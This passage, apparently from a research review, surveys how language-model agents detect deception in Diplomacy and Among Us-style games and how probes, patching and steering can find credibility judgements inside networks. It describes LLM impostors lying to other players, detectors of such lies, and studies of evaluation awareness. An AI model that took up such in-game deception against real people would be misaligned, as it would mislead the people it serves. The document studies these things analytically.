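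France also has to consider that, if Italy is lying, leaving Burgundy exposed makes France 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 worse off than guarding it. France should therefore trust Italy only if the probability that Italy keeps its word is above 0.07/(0.04 + 0.07), or about 64%. None of the three differences includes the 0.15, so France can use them to help estimate whether a message is a lie, but they aren't enough to decide whether to act on it.

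CTRL-D passes the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message to a small neural network, which outputs a probability of deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
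|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised and predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network using text and the players' strength | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Human players | 0.252 | 0.203 |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. Asking Llama 3.1 8B directly gave a precision hardly better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random, since 8% of the messages were lies. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about how current models would do.

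Most of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no proposal that it could translate into orders. When the test included only messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall rose to 0.413 and precision fell to 0.868. On a larger collection of games, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged messages with the players' later orders and confirmed 73% of the flags.

It is less clear how much the incentive calculation contributes. Flagging a message whenever bait, switch and edge all exceeded set thresholds gave a precision of only 0.140. The high precision came from a network that also saw the text, and the comparison doesn't include the same network with only the text. The training and test messages also came from the same twelve games, so the network could have learned how particular players write when they lie.

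CTRL-D raised one false alarm, when it flagged Germany's promise to Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre. Germany kept the promise, but Russia had some reason to doubt it, because Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking it.

### Winning as an impostor without deceiving anyone

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 language models from seven families play 8,718 games of a text version of Among Us. One or two impostors try to kill the other players, the crew, without being found out. The crew win by completing their tasks or by voting out every impostor. At each meeting, every living agent reported how likely it thought each other player was to be an impostor, once before anyone spoke and once just before the vote.

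The answers give separate scores for detection and deception. The detection score is one minus the average squared error of an agent's probabilities. The deception score is how far the crew's average suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 scores 0.10.

All 21 models had negative average deception scores, from −0.167 to −0.005, when they played against copies of themselves. Meetings left the crew more suspicious of the real impostors, yet the impostors won about 26% of these games. They could win without fooling anyone, by killing enough of the crew or surviving until time ran out. Crews won 92% to 94% of games against one impostor, but only 46% or 65% against two, depending on the size of the crew.

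Win rates therefore measured detection better than deception. In games between different models, a model's rating as crew correlated at 0.81 with its detection score. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with its deception score, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 models, and at 0.47 with a measure that combined kills and survival. More elaborate rating systems did no better, because they are also based only on who won.

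An impostor's lie may have worked even if the deception score is negative, because the score covers the whole meeting, in which honest players also report what they saw. If honest testimony alone would have raised suspicion from 0.30 to 0.60, a lie that kept it at 0.40 reduced suspicion by 0.20 but would still score −0.10. Replaying the meeting with the impostor silent would show how much the lie changed suspicion.

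In the games against copies, about 29% of the players whom the crew judged were impostors, so an agent that gave everyone a probability of 0.29 would get a detection score of about 0.79. Eighteen of the 21 models beat this baseline, and the best scored 0.857. In games with two impostors, however, the average scores of 0.75 and 0.78 were slightly below what this kind of uniform guess would score, so the crew's stated beliefs were informative mainly when there was one impostor.

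Some of that information came from the game program, which compared players' claims about their whereabouts with its own records and put a notice such as "LIE DETECTED" into the listeners' instructions. The program also offered impostors a menu of lies and made agents rewrite statements that broke its rules. Mirakhor added these aids so that confusion about the map would not dominate the results, but they also let a crew member identify a liar without judging the statement itself.

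Mirakhor concludes that the stated probabilities were well calibrated, with average errors below 0.02 in games between different models. But only 2% to 6% of the judged players in those data were impostors, so an agent that called everyone almost certainly innocent would also look well calibrated. The rules imply that at least 20% should be impostors, which suggests a problem in the data. In games between copies of the same model, where the share of impostors was plausible, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Mirakhor attributes the larger errors to small samples, but each model made more than 2,500 predictions, so chance seems unlikely to explain an error of 0.18.

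### Checking statements against the game log

Honest players in these games sometimes make false statements by mistake. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games in which five "geese" tried to find one "duck", the impostor. The agents saw pictures of the map as well as text. A language model split each statement into separate claims, such as "I saw Bob in the kitchen", and an ordinary program compared each claim with the log of everyone's movements. A human check of 200 claims found one error.

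The geese had no reason to lie, but 15.1% of their checkable claims about where they had been or whom they had seen were false, compared with 22.1% of the duck's checkable claims. The two figures cover slightly different kinds of claims, but together they suggest a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A goose that thinks there is a 20% chance another player is the duck should therefore raise that estimate only to about 27% after catching the player in one false claim. If it treated every false claim as proof of guilt, it would accuse many players who had only made a mistake.

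Yuan and colleagues also traced where accusations came from. In 45.0% of cases, the accuser had seen something that supported the accusation. In another 43.4%, someone else had already named the suspect at the same meeting, and 11.5% had neither basis. The second group shows how suspicion can spread through talk, although the later accuser may have reached the same conclusion independently.

After meetings in which the duck told a checkable lie, the group voted it out 75.2% of the time. The rate was 58.4% when Opus 4.7 played the geese and 86.8% when GPT-5.5 did. Yuan and colleagues call this the lie detection rate, but the geese may have voted for other reasons, such as having witnessed a kill. Testing whether the lies affected the votes would require a comparison with similar meetings in which the duck told no lie. The geese couldn't see the log, so some lies may have been impossible for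 them to detect.

The ducks' lies were crude. Only 1.3% of their false claims were near-misses, such as claiming to have been somewhere the whole time after a brief visit. By contrast, Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found that deception mostly took the form of vague or hedged statements, and outright falsehoods were rare, in 1,100 games of Among Us played by copies of Llama 3.2, an older model. The two results can both be right, because QUACK scores only claims that the log can confirm or refute, and a statement like "I was around, nothing unusual" contains little to check.

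Game records can also train agents to listen. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar and colleagues trained listening and speaking separately in a game based on Among Us. For listening, they trained the model to predict the impostor from the discussion, using the true answer as the target. For speaking, they rewarded it when its message moved other crew members' beliefs towards the real impostor. This doubled the crew's win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The listening training directly rewards judging who the impostor is, a skill that a win rate doesn't isolate. But as with the buyer that stored its bids, the model could succeed by learning how impostors in these games tend to talk, which might not help against a new kind of liar.

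### What the games mix together

Much of the suspicion in a hidden-role game comes from its rules. The players know that one of them is an impostor, so an agent that distrusts everyone from the start may look vigilant. An experimenter could include some games without an impostor, tell the players that there may or may not be one, and count how often they accuse someone in those games.

In familiar games, a model can also rely on memorised strategy. Cicero learned from more than 40,000 human games with dialogue, and language models have probably been trained on many guides to Diplomacy and Among Us. A model might accuse the player who reported the body because guides recommend it, regardless of what that player said. Most of this advice still applies when the impostor is renamed a duck.

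A player's success also depends on how the group votes, so a correct belief does not help a player whom nobody follows. In Mirakhor's games, a crew's tendency to vote together correlated with its rating at 0.83, as strongly as detection did. A player that copies a well-informed majority will vote correctly without judging anyone. Milkowski and Weninger found that crews that ejected more players won more often, while the amount of discussion made almost no difference. Recording an agent's private estimates before and after each message would separate its own judgement from the group's decision. Repeating a game with the same message from a different sender would show whether the agent takes account of who is speaking.

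### Threats and binding promises

Few studies directly test whether language models discount threats that would be irrational to carry out. The Diplomacy studies measure lies and broken commitments but do not analyse threats separately, and the hidden-role studies mostly concern claims about the past.

Cicero's prediction rule shows how an agent could discount an empty threat. Suppose a player threatens an attack, and the conversation suggests a 60% chance that it will follow through. If the attack would lower the player's own expected score by 0.02 and λ is again 0.01, the predicted chance falls to 17%. However, when planning, Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders. It did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over a whole game, so it could not work out that carrying out one costly threat might make later ones more believable.

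The human players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5%, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. If so, players may lie more to an agent they don't expect to retaliate, but the study did not vary that expectation.

Promises in Diplomacy are never binding, so the game can't be used to test whether an agent gives more weight to a promise that the sender cannot break. The fruit-trading experiment by Cao and colleagues came closer to testing this, because self-interested agents did better when binding proposals accompanied the cheap talk. But the agents could also see from the proposals what they were accepting, so the improvement may not have come from the proposals being binding.

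A cleaner test would keep the message the same and change only what the sender loses by going back on it. In the threat game described earlier, the target should refuse the original threat but give in if the threatener has made a deposit that it would forfeit by backing down. A model that always gives in or always refuses would be right in only one version. The same design works for promises. A buyer might promise to pay after delivery, with nothing binding it in one version and a third party already holding the money in the other.

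The experimenter should also ask the model how likely the sender is to follow through. A model may expect opponents to act like people, who often accept a loss to punish an unfair offer. It might then give in to the threat made without the deposit because it expects the threatener to act out of anger. This is different from failing to notice that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, and it might not be a mistake if the threatener really behaves that way.

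## How to look for an assessment inside a trained agent

A buyer's agent that turns down a car may have judged the seller unreliable, recognised a false claim, or refused because the deal was risky. Reading the agent's activations after the seller's message arrives and before the agent acts can help a researcher distinguish these reasons. Researchers usually do this with a probe trained on those activations.

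A successful probe shows that information about a signal's credibility is present in the network. To find out whether the agent uses that information, the researcher must change the activations and check whether the agent's reliance on the signal changes. Both steps require access to the network's internals, so they suit open-weight models and agents that the researcher has trained.

### Choosing what to label

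A probe learns from labelled examples. A researcher could label each message in three ways:

- by the sender's type, such as an honest or a dishonest seller
- by whether this particular message is honest
- by the receiver's reliance, such as how far it raised its bid

The best label for training a probe to find a reliability estimate is the sender's type, provided the receiver can infer it, for example from a record of the sender's past claims. To check the probe, the researcher can remove the record, and accuracy should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the two types of sender differ in some way the researcher overlooked.

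Labels for single messages need more care, because an honest seller can repeat a wrong mileage. A receiver also can't represent a claim as false unless it has some evidence about the truth. Labelling messages by whether the buyer relied on them tends to produce a probe for the buyer's decision, which also depends on the price and on what the buyer stands to lose.

The agent's mistakes are especially informative. If a probe trained on sender type correctly flags a dishonest seller but the agent trusts that seller anyway, the network probably had the information and did not act on it.

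### Recording activations and fitting a probe

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers, *h*, for each token. The researcher runs the model on many messages and saves *h* for the last token of each message.

A probe's accuracy can depend on the token and layer at which *h* is read. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs that models recognise tests, reads *h* at the last token of the prompt. This worked for five of its six models. In the sixth, the probe was near chance beyond the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens. It is safer to save *h* at several tokens and layers, and to choose between them using senders that appear in neither the training data nor the final test.

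A *logistic probe* turns *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for dishonest sellers and close to 0 for honest ones. If *w*·*h* + *b* is 2, *p* is 0.88. This is the probe's confidence that the seller is dishonest, which may be quite different from the agent's own estimate. To check whether the score tracks degrees of reliability, the researcher can add sellers who were right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time.

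The *difference of means* is simpler:

v = average h for dishonest sellers − average h for honest sellers

The score is then *v*·*h*. The two methods can give very different directions. Suppose two activations are each 1 higher on average when the seller is dishonest, but the second has three times the standard deviation from message to message and varies independently of the first. The difference of means weights them equally. The best linear classifier gives the second a ninth of the first's weight because it is noisier.

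The standard test score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest seller scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The test should use new sellers, because messages from the same seller resemble each other. It should also use new topics, such as job references or insurance claims.

### What else the probe might detect

Even a perfect AUROC does not show what a probe measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple proof, applied here to sellers. Let *T* be 1 for a dishonest seller and 0 for an honest one, and let *N* be 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. One probe outputs *T* and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*. The second gives every dishonest seller at least 1 and every honest seller at most 0.5, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. But the second probe's score also depends on whether the seller's claim is false.

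Klein found such mixtures in practice. He trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. In one model, the most accurate probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC, but rewriting only the comments about food shifted these probes' scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of this effect. At least five confounds could affect a probe for credibility.

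A probe trained to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones may instead detect false claims, because dishonest sellers usually make more of them. The training data should contain equal numbers of true and false claims from each kind of seller. The test should also report scores separately for honest sellers' false claims and dishonest sellers' true claims. Those two groups aren't enough by themselves, because a probe that only detected whether claims were true would separate them perfectly.

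**The seller's name or tone.** Each name should belong to an honest seller in half the runs and a dishonest one in the other half, with identical messages. The researcher can then change only the name and compare the effect with that of a *placebo edit*, such as swapping a neutral word for a synonym. Prompt layout should be balanced and tested in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test may respond to the prompt's format.

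The wording of the sellers' records can matter as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built difference-of-means directions from 36 combinations of wordings around the same tasks. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Adding wordings helped make comparisons between models reliable, but adding tasks did little. A researcher should therefore present the sellers' records in many ways, for example as tables, lists and prose, and use each one for both kinds of seller.

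If the agent always refuses dishonest sellers, a probe for dishonesty may instead be detecting the agent's plan to refuse. To separate the two, the researcher can include deals so safe that the agent accepts them from any seller. The researcher can also reveal the price only after the message and read the activations before the price appears, when the agent can't yet have made a decision that depends on it. The question should also vary, so that "yes" means buying in half the runs and refusing in the other half.

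An agent that lost money on a seller's cars may represent the bad outcomes rather than the seller's dishonesty. The records should therefore include honest sellers whose cars were later ruined by hail and dishonest sellers whose cars happened to rise in value, and the average profit should be the same for honest and dishonest sellers.

**A probe can learn the answer itself.** A flexible probe can memorise which sellers are dishonest if it can recognise each seller. To check for this kind of memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict words' parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each word had a random label that was the same wherever it appeared. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

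| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorising. For sellers, the control task would give each name a random label, train the probe on some of that name's messages and test it on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly adapts the control task to positions in a chain of reasoning. It also uses a second control, which shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. For sellers, this would mean shuffling the honest and dishonest labels among runs with the same name.

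*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike real tasks, because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74% on a control task, although other evidence in the paper suggested that it learned little by itself. High control accuracy may only show that the network represents the words, or here the sellers' names, very clearly. Testing on new sellers avoids much of this problem because memorised names are then useless.

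### A worked design

This design crosses the seller's honesty, the truth of the claim and the stakes. All its numbers are invented. In each conversation, the buyer's agent sees:

1. the outcomes of the seller's last 40 claims, of which 38 were true if the seller is honest and 20 if it is dishonest
2. the manufacturer's data sheet for the car
3. the seller's claim about the battery's range, which the data sheet confirms or contradicts
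4. the deposit that the buyer would lose by withdrawing later, either €20 or €2,000

The agent then reserves the car or refuses. The researcher runs 100 conversations for each of the eight combinations and reads the agent's activations after the deposit appears. A third party keeps any lost deposit, because if the seller kept it, larger stakes would give the seller more reason to lie, and an ideal buyer would trust the seller less.

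The table shows the average score in each combination for three possible probes. A high score should mean that the sender is unreliable, but this is true only of probe A. Probe C's average scores are close to the rates at which the agent refuses deals.

| Seller | Claim | Stakes | Probe A: "this sender is unreliable" | Probe B: "this claim is false" | Probe C: "I shall refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
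| Honest | True | Low | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Honest | True | High | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Honest | False | Low | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Honest | False | High | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Dishonest | True | Low | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dishonest | True | High | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Dishonest | False | Low | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dishonest | False | High | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

All three probes give their lowest score when an honest seller makes a true claim at low stakes and their highest when a dishonest seller makes a false claim at high stakes, so an experiment with only those two conditions could not distinguish the probes. The most useful combination is a dishonest seller making a true claim at low stakes, where only probe A gives a high score.

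Averaging over the other two factors shows how much each one changes the score:

| Change | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest to dishonest seller | +0.74 | +0.02 | +0.25 |
| True to false claim | +0.06 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Low to high stakes | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.55 |

A false claim is also evidence about the seller, so Probe A's small response to false claims is not necessarily a fault. Suppose the buyer estimates the chance of a false claim as (false claims + 1) / (all claims + 2). One more false claim raises its estimate for the honest seller from 7% to 9%. If the record had contained only four claims, all true, the estimate would have risen from 17% to 29%. This legitimate effect is small when the record is long, so a large response then suggests a confound.

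Real results may well be less clear. If changing the seller moved the score by 0.50 and changing the truth of the claim moved it by 0.30, the probe would be measuring a mixture of the two.

Even probe A might only measure the number of false claims in the record. To test this, the researcher can apply the probe, without retraining it, to sellers with no record, some of whom earn a commission only if the buyer believes them. If the score is higher for sellers with that incentive, the network probably uses a more general representation of unreliability. If it isn't, the agent may represent poor records and bad motives separately.

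### Patching in a different history

*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats sensitive behaviour, readable activations and causal control as three separate standards of evidence, because a model can meet one without meeting the next. A probe can succeed by detecting information that the network gathers but never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes how this can happen in a language model. If later tokens draw heavily on an earlier word, their activations will contain information about that word whether or not the model uses it afterwards.

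*Activation patching* tests for use by copying activations from one run into another. *For What Reason?* (2026) sets out the procedure, which would work as follows for the used-car buyer:

1. In the base run, the seller has a scrupulous record and recommends the car. The agent bids €9,300.
2. In the source run, the message is the same but the seller has an indiscriminate record. The agent bids €7,600, and the researcher saves *h* at one layer and token.
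3. The researcher repeats the base run but replaces *h* at that point with the saved version.

The share of the difference that the patch reproduces is

(patched bid − base bid) / (source bid − base bid)

If the patched bid is €8,450, the patch has reproduced half the effect of changing the record. As a control, the researcher should also patch in activations from a run with another scrupulous seller, which should not change the bid.

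A patch copies everything that differs between the runs at that point, possibly including the decision to bid less. The researcher can narrow it by copying only the part of *h* that lies along the probe's direction. If *v* has length 1, the patched activations are

h′ = h + [(h from source − h)·v] v

A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The original record is still in the prompt, so later tokens can attend to it and undo the change. Replacing the activations of every token after the record, at several layers, makes this less likely. But more extensive patches are more likely to put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

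### Steering and its controls

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the seller seem less reliable, and a negative α more reliable. But if the researcher measures only the bid on a recommended car, steering towards distrust looks the same as steering towards refusal. The researcher can tell the two apart by testing both of the seller's possible messages.

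If the buyer mistook the scrupulous seller for an indiscriminate one, it would bid €7,600 with or without a recommendation. That is between its two usual bids, so steering it towards distrust should lower its bid after a recommendation and *raise* its bid without one. The invented figures below show how this differs from general pessimism.

| | Bid if recommended | Bid if not recommended | Effect of the message |
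|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | €9,300 | €4,000 | €5,300 |
| Steering reduces trust in the seller | €8,500 | €5,700 | €2,800 |
| Steering makes the agent pessimistic | €8,500 | €3,200 | €5,300 |

The best direction for a probe is often not the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from the difference of means to one that also adjusts for how noisy each activation is. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than probing did. If steering along a probe's weights has no effect, a researcher should try the difference of means before concluding that the agent ignores the information.

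Large pushes can also change behaviour by disrupting the network generally. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. A random direction matched in the same way makes a good control. The researcher should also check the agent's answers about plain facts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering one concept can disturb others even when the probes for those concepts look independent.

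Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict whether a model will give in to a user. Removing the direction changed nothing in two models, where it scored 0.632 (significantly better than chance) and 0.710. In a third model, where it scored 0.778, removing it lowered the rate at which the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but a weak probe clearly needs support from an intervention such as removing the direction.

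### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only what the researcher has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, without labels. It rebuilds each *h* from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is how active that feature is. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, so most *f* values are zero for any one token. The researcher then looks at which texts activate a feature and guesses what it stands for. In the used-car design, the candidates would be features more active for dishonest sellers in all four combinations of truth and stakes.

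Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution, *f* × *d*, from *h*. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this to test which parts of a truth probe mattered to a model's behaviour. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features from both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout.

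So even a probe whose direction affects behaviour can put most of its weight on features that hardly affect that behaviour. The dictionary is also only an approximation, and it may fail to reconstruct some of what the agent uses.

### Reading single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought individual *neurons*, the network's basic units, were too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts.

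In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include.

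Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a fairer comparison, reporting that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 sampled neurons from the same model. Better tools therefore seem to explain much of the increase, though the standard for deciding that a neuron has one main meaning may also have changed.

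Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

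Researchers disagree about how many neurons they would have to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study of 23 models, allowed the same rise in error and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

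Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that understanding some of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination.

Looking at individual neurons avoids having to train a detector on labels that may contain a confound. But a neuron that responds to text about lying might only detect the word "fraud", and an estimate of one seller's reliability could be spread over many neurons. A promising neuron needs to be tested with the same crossed design and interventions as a probe.

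### Small reinforcement-learning agents

A researcher can look inside a small agent more directly. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. Some also predict the reward from each possible action. Suppose the buyer has learned such predictions and a purchase ends the game, with a sound car worth €10,000 and an unsound one €4,000. If *p* is the probability that the car is sound, then

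value of buying = 10,000p + 4,000(1 − p) − price

If the agent predicts a value of €1,280 at a price of €8,000, the implied *p* is 0.88. The researcher can then query the agent at other prices. If its estimate is consistent, it should predict €2,280 at €7,000 and −€220 at €9,500. A harder test is to change what a sound car is worth, which exposed the buyer with stored bids.

Past reward is a more serious confound in the value function, because the value function is trained to predict reward. In *actor-critic* training, one part of the agent chooses actions and another, the value function, predicts their value. After training, the agent can act without the value function. A reliability estimate found there may therefore never affect a purchase, so the researcher still has to intervene on the part that chooses actions.

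An agent with a *recurrent* network keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it after each observation. The researcher can save the memory after an honest seller's history and after a dishonest one's, then give the agent the same message with each memory and compare its bids. If the memory is all the agent retains of the past, swapping it has the same effect as swapping the histories. This avoids the problem of the record remaining in the prompt, but swapping the whole memory therefore proves little. The researcher can learn more by swapping one part at a time to find the smallest part that changes the agent's reliance on the seller without changing how it values the car.

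Small agents also take little compute to retrain. The researcher can train twenty copies from different random starting points and check whether the same kind of estimate appears in each. The researcher can also train some agents in a world where dishonest sellers offer bad cars, and others in a world where honest and dishonest sellers offer equally good cars. If a probe built in the first world stops working in the second, it was probably detecting expected losses.

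## What has been found inside networks

Researchers have found information about a source's credibility inside several language models, and in some cases have shown that it affects the models' answers. However, most of this work uses fixed texts, such as a news article or a note attached to a trivia question, so it provides little evidence about how a model assesses a sender that adapts its messages to be believed.

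### How much a news outlet's name counts

The most detailed study concerns vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed a model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B screenshots of neutral news articles under the names of eight real outlets. Four had good reputations, including Reuters and the BBC, and four had worse ones, including The Sun and the National Enquirer. They asked the model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared its scores for the two possible answers:

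credibility = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

A credibility of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The averages ranged from +6.32 for The New York Times (a 99.8% probability of "Yes") to −4.59 for the National Enquirer (1%). The order largely agreed with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The rank correlation was 0.88, though with only eight outlets the interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. In one clear error, the model rated the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, which the website ranks higher. The model also separated the reputable outlets from the others when it was shown their logos instead of their names.

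The two groups differed in layout as well as name, with the reputable outlets always in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one. When the page had no name, the broadsheet layout scored about 1 point higher, so layout may explain roughly a sixth of the 5.79-point gap between the groups.

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The table gives the model's average credibility scores.

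| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Less reputable outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the outlet moved the score by 5.83 points on average, and changing the sourcing moved it by 3.25, so the outlet had 1.79 times the effect (interval 1.41 to 2.36). Subtracting 1 point from the outlet's effect to account for layout would lower the ratio to about 1.5.

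Liao and Cao describe this as the source overriding the evidence, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because they asked about the news *source* and an outlet's reputation is a good reason for an answer. An ideal reader would also combine reputation with evidence, and which matters more would depend on the outlets and articles. Two outlets of middling reputation would give a lower ratio than The New York Times and the National Enquirer. The ratio also varied between models, from 0.44 in SmolVLM-2B to 3.44 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

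The model could tell whether an article cited specific sources. When Liao and Cao asked it, its answers depended almost entirely on the article's text and hardly at all on the outlet. Telling it to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap between the two groups by 89%.

### Why credibility was readable before it mattered

Liao and Cao first trained probes to separate the reputable outlets from the others, to find where in the network this judgement arises. The probes were perfect at all 28 layers, including the first, which is suspiciously early for a judgement of credibility. Probes averaged 64% on a control task that gave each outlet a random label, which suggests that they could partly recognise individual names. But memorised names can't explain why the original probes were also perfect on outlets left out of their training. The layout could explain this, because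 it always revealed which group an outlet belonged to.

Liao and Cao therefore trained a second kind of probe to predict the model's own credibility scores for outlets left out of the probe's training data. This probe worked best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in those scores.

Researchers tested for causal influence by patching. They ran the model on a National Enquirer page and replaced the last token's activations at one layer with those from a Daily Mail page that had the same layout and article. *Transfer* is the share of the difference between the two pages' scores that the patch reproduces. In a second experiment, they patched between pages that differed in outlet and between pages that differed in sourcing.

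| Layer | Daily Mail into National Enquirer | Other changes of outlet | Changes of sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

In the first experiment, the Daily Mail's average score was +1.48 and the National Enquirer's was −4.59. Transfer was close to zero up to layer 18, so a patch at that layer would raise the National Enquirer's score only to about −4.3. A patch at layer 21 would raise it to about +0.6 and change the answer to "Yes".

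This difference probably arises because the model produces its answer from the last token. In the early layers, that token already carries some information about the page, and a probe can use any of it that correlates with reputation. Replacing this early information has little effect on the answer, because the rest of the page still shows the National Enquirer and later layers keep copying information from it to the last token. By about layer 21, most of the information that decides the answer has reached the last token, so replacing it changes the answer.

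These results show at which layers the judgement reaches the last token, but the network may form it in earlier layers, at the tokens of the outlet's name. Patching those tokens layer by layer would test this. High transfer in the final layers is also partly automatic, because a patch at the last layer replaces everything that determines the answer. The band of layers looks wider in the second experiment, where transfer was already 0.46 at layer 18.

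Liao and Cao found the same pattern at the same relative depth in InternVL3-8B. They treat this as an independent replication, but both models were developed from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the agreement is less surprising than it seems.

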